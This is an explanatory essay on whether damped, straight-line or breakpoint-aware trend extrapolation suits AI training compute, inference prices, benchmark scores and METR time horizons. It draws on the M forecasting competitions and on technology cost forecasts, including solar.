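# What forecasting competitions imply for extrapolating AI compute, cost and capability trends

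## AI trend series and three ways to extend them

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by carrying its past growth forward. AI forecasters rely on it heavily because several measures have grown or shrunk by a large and fairly steady percentage each year: the computation developers use to train a model, the price users pay to run one, and the length of the tasks models can finish. Because these changes compound, two forecasters who agree about every past data point can end up far apart within a few years if one expects the growth rate to hold and the other expects it to fade.

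Statisticians have a large body of evidence on how to extend a trend. In a forecasting competition, the organisers collect hundreds or thousands of series, hide the latest values of each, and score many methods on the hidden part. Methods that let the trend fade, or "damped" it, usually produced better forecasts. But the series came mostly from business and economics. In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, Gardner and McKenzie (1985) ran the first thorough test of the standard damping method on 1,001 series, of which 538 recorded company or industry sales, 319 macroeconomic quantities and 114 population figures. Sales rarely grow as fast as the computation used to train leading AI models, which has multiplied four- or fivefold every year for a decade.

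The evidence for damping may carry over to AI, since noise can exaggerate recent growth in any series and no quantity multiplies forever. But it may not apply if damping won in the competitions mainly on series with weak, erratic trends.

### The four series

**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, keeps a database of notable models and estimates their training compute where it can. Its estimates are about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.1-fold a year across all notable models from 2010 to May 2024, but 5.3-fold among frontier models, meaning those in the top ten by training compute when they came out. It advised summarising recent growth as four- to fivefold a year.

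On a linear chart tall enough to show GPT-4, GPT-3 would be barely above zero and earlier models would be invisible. A logarithmic scale gives every tenfold increase the same height, so exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) states the growth rate of frontier language models since 2020 in three equivalent ways: fivefold a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

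**Inference price** is what a user pays to run a model at a stated level of capability, usually per million tokens (words or pieces of words). The level has to be stated because the best model on sale is often expensive, even as the price of last year's quality falls. Epoch AI fixes a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, and tracks the price of reaching it. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88% and cost $0.18, about 200 times less. Epoch AI repeated this for different scores on six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score.

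The unit used to measure cost also matters. A model that writes long answers can be expensive per solved problem even if its price per token is low. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold a year on another.

**Benchmark scores** are percentages of test questions answered correctly, so unlike the other series, they cannot pass 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard set of expert questions, the newsletter Understanding AI reports a rise from 13.4% for the best model at the test's release in early 2025 to 44.7% for Gemini 3.1. That is a 3.3-fold increase, and another of the same size would give 149%. A logarithmic scale therefore doesn't help. Scores tend to follow an S-shape, rising slowly at the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, where the test no longer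 separates one model from another.

To get a longer series out of many short-lived tests, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* on one common scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α_b sets how steeply scores on the benchmark climb. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index has no ceiling. Researchers plot it on a linear scale because it already behaves rather like a logarithm. Ho and colleagues found that each fixed increase in capability goes with multiplying the length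 of task a model can handle by a fixed factor (R² = 0.85 across the models they compared). A straight-line forecast of the ECI adds the same number of points every year.

**Time horizon** is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, introduced the measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, from recognising a shell script among four file names (three seconds) to speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies (eight hours). They timed skilled professionals on most of them and estimated the rest, then ran each agent about eight times per task. For every agent they fitted

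probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where *t* is the human time for the task and β sets how fast success drops as tasks get longer. At *t = h* the probability is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A straight line through the logarithm of *h* against release date gave a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. The horizon is also weak evidence about work outside software, machine learning and cybersecurity, because most of the tasks used to measure it come from those fields.

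Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of their trend more than any single point on it, because a set of tasks that happens to be unusually easy or hard shifts the estimates for all models together. METR (2026) later provided some support for this. It re-measured models from 2023 onwards on a revised set of tasks, kept the old figures for three earlier models, and got the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days.

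A subtler problem is that equal steps on the time-horizon scale don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and estimated how hard each was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on the chart. A bend in the time-horizon line might reflect this unevenness rather than a change in the pace of progress. Long time horizons are also hard to measure. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its 2026 tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added in November that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

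### The three rules

All three rules start from the current level and slope (growth per period) of the series' logarithm, or of the ECI itself.

**Straight-line extrapolation** adds the full slope every period:

forecast at *h* periods = current level + slope × h

**A damped trend** replaces *h* with a sum that grows more and more slowly:

forecast at *h* periods = current level + slope × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

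The damping parameter φ is the fraction of each period's growth that carries over to the next. At φ = 1 the forecast is the straight line, and at φ = 0 it stays at the current level. For φ between 0 and 1, total further growth cannot exceed slope × φ/(1 − φ). For a falling price, the slope is negative and the same expression limits the total further decline.

Take training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range, and φ = 0.9 a year.

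| Years ahead | Straight line (multiple of start) | Damped, φ = 0.9 (multiple of start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 13 |
| 3 | 91 | 39 |
| 4 | 410 | 105 |
| 5 | 1,845 | 255 |

In the fifth year, compute still grows 2.4-fold under the damped forecast, which would be explosive growth in almost any other industry. Yet by the end of that year the forecast is about a seventh of the straight-line figure. It eventually levels off at a multiple of roughly 757,000, which the straight line reaches in year nine. Small changes in φ also matter a great deal. The five-year multiple is about 1,190 when φ is 0.98 and 57 when it is 0.8.

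The effect of φ depends on the period it applies to. If φ were 0.9 per quarter instead of per year, compute would grow only about 20-fold in five years. Most series in the competitions were monthly or quarterly, so a φ borrowed from them has to be converted to a yearly value first.

The competitions' version also differs in that Gardner and McKenzie applied the formula to the series itself, not to its logarithm, so φ = 1 meant adding the same *amount* every period. They allowed that φ above 1 would produce exponential growth, but called it "probably a dangerous option in an automatic forecasting model". For training compute, their φ = 1 would fall far short of the trend. Repeating last year's absolute increase gives a multiple of about 5 after five years, while keeping the same growth rate gives 1,845. The formula therefore has to be applied to logarithms here, which means that a damped AI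 forecast still shows exponential growth, but at a falling rate. Gardner and McKenzie also fitted φ to each series rather than fixing it in advance, expecting a value near 1 where the trend was strong and a lower one where it was noisy or erratic.

**Breakpoint-aware extrapolation** addresses the risk that the slope itself is out of date. The forecaster looks for a breakpoint, a date at which the growth rate or level changed lastingly, fits separate trends on either side, and extends only the latest. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) applies the fitting step to training compute. It reports that compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, roughly in step with the improvement of computer chips, and every 5.7 months from 2010, with the arrival of deep learning. Over a decade, the old rate multiplies compute by about 50 and the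 new one by about two million, a far larger difference than any sensible choice of φ would make.

Finding the break partly requires judgement. Sevilla and colleagues also separated a group of very large models from late 2015 onwards, and conceded that they had first picked the group by intuition and justified it afterwards. Allowing for a break can lower a forecast as well as raise it. When Epoch AI did so in its frontier series, estimated growth after 2018 was 4.2-fold a year instead of 5.3-fold, which reduces a five-year multiple from about 4,200 to about 1,300. A forecaster can also combine the rules by taking the slope after the latest break and then damping it.

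### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts of an exponential series can miss by whole multiples, and ordinary percentage error handles such misses badly. Suppose that compute in the example in fact grows 1,000-fold over the five years. The straight-line forecast of 1,845 is then 85% too high and the damped forecast of 255 is 74% too low, so damping wins. But the damped forecast is off by a factor of 3.9 and the straight line by a factor of 1.8. The trouble is that a forecast can never be more than 100% too low, while it can be too high by any percentage at all, which favours cautious forecasts of anything that grows. (With falling prices the bias runs the other way, since a damped price forecast tends to err on the high side.)

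Log error removes the asymmetry. It is the difference between the logarithm of the forecast and the logarithm of the outcome. In base 2 it counts doublings, and here it is 0.9 for the straight line and 2.0 for the damped trend. The two rules tie by log error when compute grows about 690-fold, and by percentage error when it grows 1,050-fold. For any outcome between those figures, the ranking depends on which measure is used. Gardner and McKenzie scored their methods by percentage error. This did little harm because their typical misses were 10 or 20%, and the two measures nearly agree for errors of that size, but it would be a poor choice for AI forecasts. For benchmark scores the natural units are percentage points, or index points for the ECI.

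The date of a forecast also matters. In a backtest, a researcher fits a method to data up to some past date and scores its forecasts against what followed. The competitions are large backtests. Gardner and McKenzie, for example, held back the last six values of each yearly series, the last eight of each quarterly series and the last eighteen of each monthly series.

Backtests are quick, but it is easy to let later data leak into them. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, applied growth of four- to fivefold a year, and got 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model by March 2023. Its estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, falls within that range, but the growth rate came from data that already included GPT-4. When Epoch AI used only models from before GPT-3, the candidate rates ranged from 3.2-fold a year for all notable models to 6.9-fold for frontier models. From the same starting point, those rates give about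 0.8 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The GPT-4 estimate still falls within this range, but the range is so wide that the match is much weaker evidence for the method.

A forecast published in advance, with a number and a date, cannot leak in this way, but few such forecasts about AI have come due. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of predictions about human-level AI, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Some of the best-known extrapolations will not come due for years. Kwa and colleagues projected that their trend would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, and Ho and colleagues projected a capability score for October 2028.

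Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, provides a shorter test. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and extending the 2019–2025 trend in a straight line gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that growth had recently sped up and published a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one doubling below Cotra's median with ten months left in the year. The 95% interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, which is wider than the 2.9-doubling gap between the straight-line and damped forecasts after five years in the compute example.

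## What forecasting competitions found about damping trends

Most of the evidence for damping comes from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen et al., 1982) reports the first, M1, which compared 24 methods on up to 1,001 series and scored them by five measures, including the mean and median percentage error. Specialists ran the methods they knew best, whereas one person had run all the methods in an earlier study. Forecasts for the 181 yearly series went six years ahead.

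Simple exponential smoothing, one of the simplest methods, estimates the current level as a weighted average of past values, with most weight on recent ones, and forecasts that the series will stay at that level. Holt's method, also among the simplest, estimates the slope in the same way and extends it in a straight line. Among 21 methods in M1, Holt's ranked on average about one place better than simple smoothing on yearly series and slightly worse on monthly series. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that this was because chance movements matter much more in monthly and company data than in yearly national statistics. AI forecasts usually look years ahead, and M1's yearly results don't support ignoring the trend.

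Straight-line forecasts typically overshot at long horizons. One of the most accurate methods at those horizons was FORSYS, a proprietary sales-forecasting system that damped every trend and damped noisy trends the most. Gardner and McKenzie wanted a similar benefit from a simple formula, so they added the damping parameter φ to Holt's method.

### The gain in M1

Gardner and McKenzie ran Holt's method with and without damping on all 1,001 series. The table gives the average percentage errors.

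| Periods ahead | Series still in the test | Mean error, Holt | Mean error, damped | Median error, Holt | Median error, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 8.7 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | all | 14.1 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| 6 | all | 19.7 | 17.9 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 8 | quarterly, monthly | 20.0 | 17.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 12 | monthly | 19.9 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 18 | monthly | 24.8 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 11.9 |
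| Overall | | 18.1 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The largest gains from damping, at 12 periods and beyond, come entirely from monthly series, so they apply to forecasts of 12 to 18 months. At six periods, the longest horizon that includes yearly series, damping cut the mean error by about a tenth but slightly raised the median. This suggests that it reduced the largest errors but did little for the typical forecast.

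Gardner and McKenzie also broke down the results for a sample of 111 series. Only 20 were yearly, and most of those had a strong trend. The fitting procedure set φ below 1 for about four of the yearly series, and accuracy was about the same as with Holt's method. Quarterly and monthly trends were far more erratic, and the procedure damped more than 70% of those series, which improved accuracy. In a later paper, Gardner and McKenzie found that damping also helped in a version of the method for seasonal data, again mostly at long horizons.

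Damping accounted for less than a third of the total reduction in mean error that Gardner and McKenzie achieved with Holt's method. In the original competition, the method's mean error was 22.9% overall and 48.3% at eighteen months. Choosing better starting values for the level and slope reduced the overall error to 18.1%, and adding damping reduced it further to 16.2%.

They also considered FORSYS too conservative. It generally had the best median errors in M1 but a poor mean error, because damping every trend led to a few extremely large misses. When a series had a real, strong trend, FORSYS's long-range forecasts fell well below the outcome.

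### M3, M4 and the later competitions

The M3 competition of 2000 had 3,003 series, of which 645 were yearly, again with a six-year horizon. Damped smoothing again beat Holt's method. Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, cite an average error of 13.6% for it across all series and horizons. The Theta method won, with 13.0%. Theta fits a straight line to the whole history, then adds half the line's slope to a forecast from simple smoothing. Like the damped trend, it forecasts less growth than the past trend would imply, but its growth continues indefinitely at half the past amount instead of fading out.

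M4, held in 2018, was far larger. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. These included 23,000 yearly series, some with only 13 observations, and the yearly horizon was still six years. On the competition's overall score, where a no-change forecast counts as 1 and lower is better, Holt's method scored 0.97, the damped trend 0.91 and the winning entry 0.82. *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes the winner, which combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that all six pure machine-learning entries lost to Comb, a plain average of simple, Holt and damped smoothing.

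Damping beat Holt's method on two error measures with opposite biases, so a bias towards low forecasts does not explain its success. M1 used ordinary percentage error, which favours low forecasts of anything that grows. M3 and M4 used a "symmetric" version that divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the outcome. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) point out in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* that this version favours high forecasts. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 150 has an error of 40% and a forecast of 50 has an error of 67%.

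Castle and colleagues, whose own entry scored 0.865 in M4, put "dampen trends/growth rates" first among their principles for economic forecasting. One difficulty in applying the competition results to AI is that Gardner and McKenzie damped the series itself, while an AI forecast has to damp its logarithm. Castle and colleagues, however, built a simplified Theta method that takes logarithms of about 97% of M4's yearly series and halves the average growth rate. On M3's yearly series its error was 16.1%, against 16.7% for ordinary Theta. Damping on a logarithmic scale can therefore produce accurate forecasts, at least for economic series. But they did not test the same method with the full growth rate, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the halving.

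The next two competitions, M5 and M6, add almost nothing about trends because multi-year growth barely matters over such short periods. M5 entrants forecast daily sales at Walmart stores 28 days ahead, and M6 entrants forecast the relative returns of 100 stocks and funds over four weeks.

### How often fitting leaves a trend undamped

Because the forecaster fits φ to each series, damped smoothing can reduce to a simpler method, such as Holt's when φ is 1. The other fitted parameters can also reach their limits, for example when the best slope is one that never changes as new data arrive. Gardner and McKenzie fitted the method to all 3,003 M3 series and counted how often each special case appeared. They did this twice, once estimating the starting slope from the first five observations ("local") and once from the whole fitted history ("global").

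| Fitted case | All series, local (%) | Yearly, local (%) | All series, global (%) | Yearly, global (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend fades (φ between 0 and 1)** | | | | |
| Standard damped trend, slope updated | 43.0 | 25.9 | 27.8 | 11.8 |
| Smoothed level, initial slope fades | 24.8 | 17.7 | 23.5 | 15.8 |
| Latest value, initial slope fades | 7.8 | 18.3 | 9.6 | 21.4 |
| Fixed curve that flattens | 8.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
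| **Trend continues (φ = 1)** | | | | |
| Holt's method, slope updated | 10.0 | 17.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Smoothed level, fixed slope | 2.4 | 3.6 | 11.6 | 7.1 |
| Latest value, fixed slope | 2.5 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 24.3 |
| Fixed straight line | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| **No trend (φ = 0)** | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Gardner and McKenzie had expected the method to reduce often to Holt's method or to simple smoothing, but neither happened often. A common result was a slope early in the series that gradually died out.

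The φ = 1 rows add up to 15% of all series with local starting values and 30% with global ones. The shares are 29% and 43% for yearly series, but only 5% and 21% for monthly series. So even in ordinary business and economic data, roughly three or four yearly series in ten fit best with a trend that does not fade. The share depends heavily on the starting values, and accuracy is little help in choosing between them, since the average error was 13.5% with local values and 13.8% with global ones.

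These shares don't show how strongly each trend was damped. A series with φ = 0.99 counts as damped even though its forecast is nearly straight for several years, while Gardner later reported that about half the damped series had almost no trend left in their forecasts. The procedure also chooses φ to give the best forecasts one period ahead within the known history. A fitted value of 1 therefore means that the slope had been steady from one period to the next, which doesn't show whether the trend lasted through the six hidden years.

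### The Golden Rule and Gardner's objections

Armstrong, Green and Graefe turned such findings into general advice in *Golden Rule of Forecasting: Be Conservative* (2015), a checklist for keeping forecasts close to what is already known. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (2015), Gardner welcomed the checklist but disagreed with much of its advice on trends.

Gardner agrees with Armstrong, Green and Graefe that forecasters should damp the trend of a variable or unstable series. The three would also damp a trend heavily, or drop it altogether, when known causes should push the series the other way. Gardner objected that this requires a forecaster to notice changes in those causes as they happen, or to predict them.

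Another rule in the checklist applies when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data. It recommends damping the trend towards zero or averaging it with the trends of similar series. Gardner thought this too cautious. He gave the example of forecasting how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, where mergers and policy changes often make the older data irrelevant but there can still be strong reasons to expect growth. The rule would also apply to long-range AI forecasts. METR's time-horizon trend starts with models from 2019, so a forecast made in 2026 for 2035 would extend nine years ahead based on about seven years of data.

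Finally, when recent and long-term trends point in different directions, the checklist favours adjusting the recent trend towards the long-term one. Gardner knew of no evidence for this, and noted that every lasting change begins as a short-term departure. For example, when a product's sales have passed their peak, a forecast pulled towards the long-term trend will be too high. Taken literally, the rule barely applies to AI growth that has sped up, because the old and new trends point in the same direction.

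Gardner preferred to let the fitted φ determine the damping. This matters for AI forecasts because if a forecaster applied the method to the logarithm of a steep, smooth series, φ would probably come out close to 1 and the forecast close to the straight line. Anyone who wants substantial damping for such a series has to impose it for reasons other than the fit.

Gardner took a broader case for caution from Steven Schnaars's *Megamistakes*, a 1989 review of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Schnaars found that forecasters had mostly predicted too much growth, and that their errors were largest where they had extrapolated accelerating trends. That evidence is closer to AI than company sales are. But it concerns forecasts that people had chosen to publish, often about new products with little sales history, so it doesn't directly test a rule for extending a measured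 series.

While working for the US Navy in the 1980s, Gardner worried about over-forecasting demand for spare parts, which leaves warehouses full. In a later test on a Navy supply system, damped smoothing allowed a 7% cut in inventory investment compared with simple smoothing, worth $30 million, while undamped trends consistently overestimated demand. There is little independent evidence of this kind. Gardner reviewed 65 studies that had used exponential smoothing on real data outside the competitions and found that only seven had considered the damped trend, five of which Gardner had written. Gardner called the damped trend the most accurate extrapolation method on average, but conceded that it "may under-forecast in some time series, especially strongly trending series".

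### When the forecaster knows the cause

The main exception to general damping is rule-based forecasting, which Collopy and Armstrong introduced in 1992. After studying how five forecasting experts worked, they wrote 99 rules for weighting four simple methods: a no-change forecast, a regression line and two kinds of undamped smoothing. The weights depended on 18 features of each series, some of them statistical, such as the amount of variation, and others based on knowledge of the subject.

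The analyst judged which "causal forces" were acting on the series. Growth forces push a series up whatever its recent direction, decay forces push it down, and other forces support or oppose the current trend. The rules kept more of the trend in the forecast when these forces agreed with it, and reduced it when they conflicted. On yearly M1 series, the system beat an equal-weighted average of the four methods. It did best when trends were significant, uncertainty was low, the series was stable and the analyst knew the subject well.

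*Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing* (Gardner, 1999) compared Collopy and Armstrong's system with damped smoothing, which they hadn't done. It also included an automated system by Vokurka and colleagues, which identified features of the series without an analyst, and a variant in which a person chose the method after looking at the graph. The table shows median percentage errors on 90 yearly series, averaged across three groups.

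| Method | One year ahead | Six years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based forecasting (Collopy and Armstrong) | 3.0 | 11.9 |
| Damped trend | 2.8 | 14.8 |
| Person choosing a method | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| Automated rules (Vokurka and colleagues) | 3.6 | 17.0 |
| Equal-weighted average | 6.9 | 21.3 |
| No change | 5.8 | 26.0 |

Damped smoothing and the rule-based system were about equally accurate one year ahead. Six years ahead, the rule-based system's error was about a fifth lower. Gardner stressed that results varied between groups. At the longer horizon, the rule-based system was clearly more accurate in two groups but less accurate in the third, which contained mostly well-behaved series. Gardner could not test the differences for statistical significance because the earlier papers did not report errors for each series.

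A few strange series explain part of the gap. One had fallen by 10% over the last six years of its known history, so damped smoothing forecast a further decline, but the series then grew by 250%. Removing that series and one other from the first group of 18 lowered the damped trend's six-year error from 16.9% to 12.3%, close to the rule-based system's 13.0% on the full group. In the second group, removing six strange series lowered the damped trend's error only from 16.1% to 15.9%, compared with the rule-based system's 9.1% on the full group.

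The automated rules did much worse at six years than the system that used causal judgements, but the two systems also differed in their methods and rules, so the comparison cannot isolate the value of knowing the causes. A later version with 64 rules and no subject knowledge was only slightly more accurate than the damped trend on M3's yearly series. That result is consistent with causal knowledge being useful, though M3 is a different set of data.

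Gardner's damped forecasts also involved some judgement. Before fitting, Gardner looked at graphs of all 126 available yearly series and cut off the early data in 16 where it seemed irrelevant, for example because of a huge early jump. This simple form of breakpoint-aware extrapolation lowered the median error over all horizons slightly, from 8.1% to 7.8%.

### Short, noisy and anonymous series

The later competitions, M3 and M4, could not have tested causal forces. Castle and colleagues point out that the organisers removed the names and dates of the series, which rules out subject expertise. A contestant could not know whether a rising line was the population of a country or the sales of a fad. Even M1 provided no data on causal variables, as Armstrong and Lusk (1983) noted in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, although an analyst could still learn something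 from the names of its series. When forecasters don't know what the series measure, moderate damping is a sensible policy for the whole collection. The competitions tested that policy very thoroughly, but they did not test whether someone who knows why a series is growing should damp it as well.

The typical competition series also grew slowly relative to its noise. Castle and colleagues reproduced the main features of M4's yearly data with average growth of about 3% a year, ordinary yearly noise of about 6%, and occasional large shocks. When noise is twice the growth rate, a short history gives only a rough estimate of the slope, and halving that estimate will often bring the forecast closer to the truth.

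On a logarithmic scale, growth of 4.5-fold a year is about 50 times as fast as growth of 3% a year. To be as noisy relative to its growth rate as a series growing 3% a year, training compute would typically have to land a factor of 20 above or below its usual yearly growth. Frontier training compute has been far less erratic than that.

Castle and colleagues also simulated series with different amounts of growth and noise. They compared their halved-trend method with a more elaborate one that averages it with two other cautious forecasts, which rely more on the growth pattern in the data. On typical M4-like series, the elaborate method's error was only 4% lower. It was 14% lower when they halved the noise, 12% lower when they raised average growth from 3% to 5%, and 26% lower when they made growth speed up. Halving the trend is therefore a poorer rule when growth is steadier or faster, even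 within the range of ordinary economic data.

Low noise makes the past slope easier to measure, but a smooth trend can still stop suddenly if it reaches a physical limit or funding runs out. Averages over thousands of unnamed series give no information about when that will happen to a particular one.

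## How simple trends have done on other technologies

Technology costs resemble AI trends more closely than company sales do, because many technologies have become cheaper by a fairly steady percentage each year for decades. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested six formulas for such declines on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

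The two formulas that matter most here are Moore's law and Wright's law. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, which is straight-line extrapolation on a log scale. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Production had usually grown exponentially, so cumulative production doubled at regular intervals and the two laws implied nearly the same costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise reports that when one law overestimated progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Nagy and colleagues found that errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. They excluded from the comparison one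 formula that combined the two laws, because its forecasts were so erratic, even though it fitted the past well.

### A straight line with error bands

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied how large the error in a straight-line forecast is likely to be. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes from the previous year's value by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The forecast therefore starts from the latest value and adds the average past yearly change for each year ahead. Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a regression line to the whole history and extended it. Starting from the latest value was more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

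If *m* is the number of past yearly changes used, *h* the number of years ahead and *K* the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, then

expected squared log error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

In the last bracket, the *h* term comes from future shocks, which accumulate and which no method can predict, and the *h²/m* term comes from error in estimating the slope. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the fitted history. Damping can reduce only the slope error, so if the true growth rate is constant, it helps little at horizons much shorter than the history.

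Solar panels had yearly shocks of about 0.15 in natural logarithms. With that value, the formula gives these typical misses:

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 2.9 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five past changes. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seemed to be because shocks were correlated from year to year, with a bad year tending to follow another. When they added a parameter for this correlation and set it to 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at almost every horizon. With this adjustment, the table's ten-year error for forecasts based on 16 past changes would rise from a factor of 1.9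 to about 2.4.

However, they chose 0.63 because it matched those same forecast errors. Averaging the values estimated from the individual technologies gave 0.25, which made the error bands too narrow. A forecaster who did not yet have those errors to match could easily have published bands that were too narrow.

Forecasts were more accurate with longer histories. Errors fell as *m* rose from 4 to 16, roughly as they should if each technology's rate of improvement were constant. Some series contained breakpoints, but these were too small or too rare to make the forecasts much worse overall. Farmer and Lafond detected no bias in either direction in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast, which is the kind of error damping would correct, but few series were long enough to test such horizons.

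None of the 53 technologies improved as fast as the AI series. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell about 2.3-fold a year, whereas the slowest fall in inference prices that Epoch AI measured was 9-fold a year. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, roughly in proportion to their rate of improvement, so error bands based on solar panels would be much too narrow for AI.

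### Solar costs and the experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts made from past dates using versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. They checked both against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre.

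Both approaches were too pessimistic, with median forecasts of the 2019 cost too high for five of the six technologies. Damping the models would have made their forecasts even higher. Meng and colleagues suggest that new policies and market changes had sped up progress across the energy sector. A common cause may therefore have pushed all the technologies the same way, so the result is weaker evidence than six independent cases would be.

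Experts may be better at describing a technology than at forecasting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* presents a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Analysts then look up how fast costs have usually fallen for technologies of that type. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped 83–100% of actual costs.

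The largest documented forecasting errors are for solar power. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams running the large energy and economic models that inform climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. The average projection therefore implied a 2020 cost almost four times too high, while extending the long-run decline of roughly 10% a year would have given one about 1.8 times too high.

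The models often used Wright's law, but modellers also capped how fast solar power could spread and set "floor costs" below which the price could never fall. Way and colleagues found no empirical evidence for such floors, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them. The modellers did not offer their scenarios as forecasts, but governments used them for planning. *Clean technology cost projections*, a more recent compilation, reports that many solar and battery projections are still too pessimistic.

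### Official forecasts of solar capacity

Forecasts of the world's solar capacity were even further off. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook 2012* reported that solar generation had grown by 42% a year between 2000 and 2010. Its central scenario, which assumed existing policies and cautious implementation of announced ones, projected growth of about 26% a year until 2020 and then 6% a year until 2035. pv magazine reported that this meant capacity would rise from 67 gigawatts (GW) in 2011 to just over 600 GW in 2035. By the end of 2025, capacity was already close to 3,000 GW, according to IEA-PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026), nearly five times the projection for 2035.

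The US government's forecasters did no better. EIA's *International Energy Outlook 2016* projected 144 GW of solar capacity in 2025 for all of Asia outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. IEA-PVPS puts China alone at about 1,464 GW, ten times as much.

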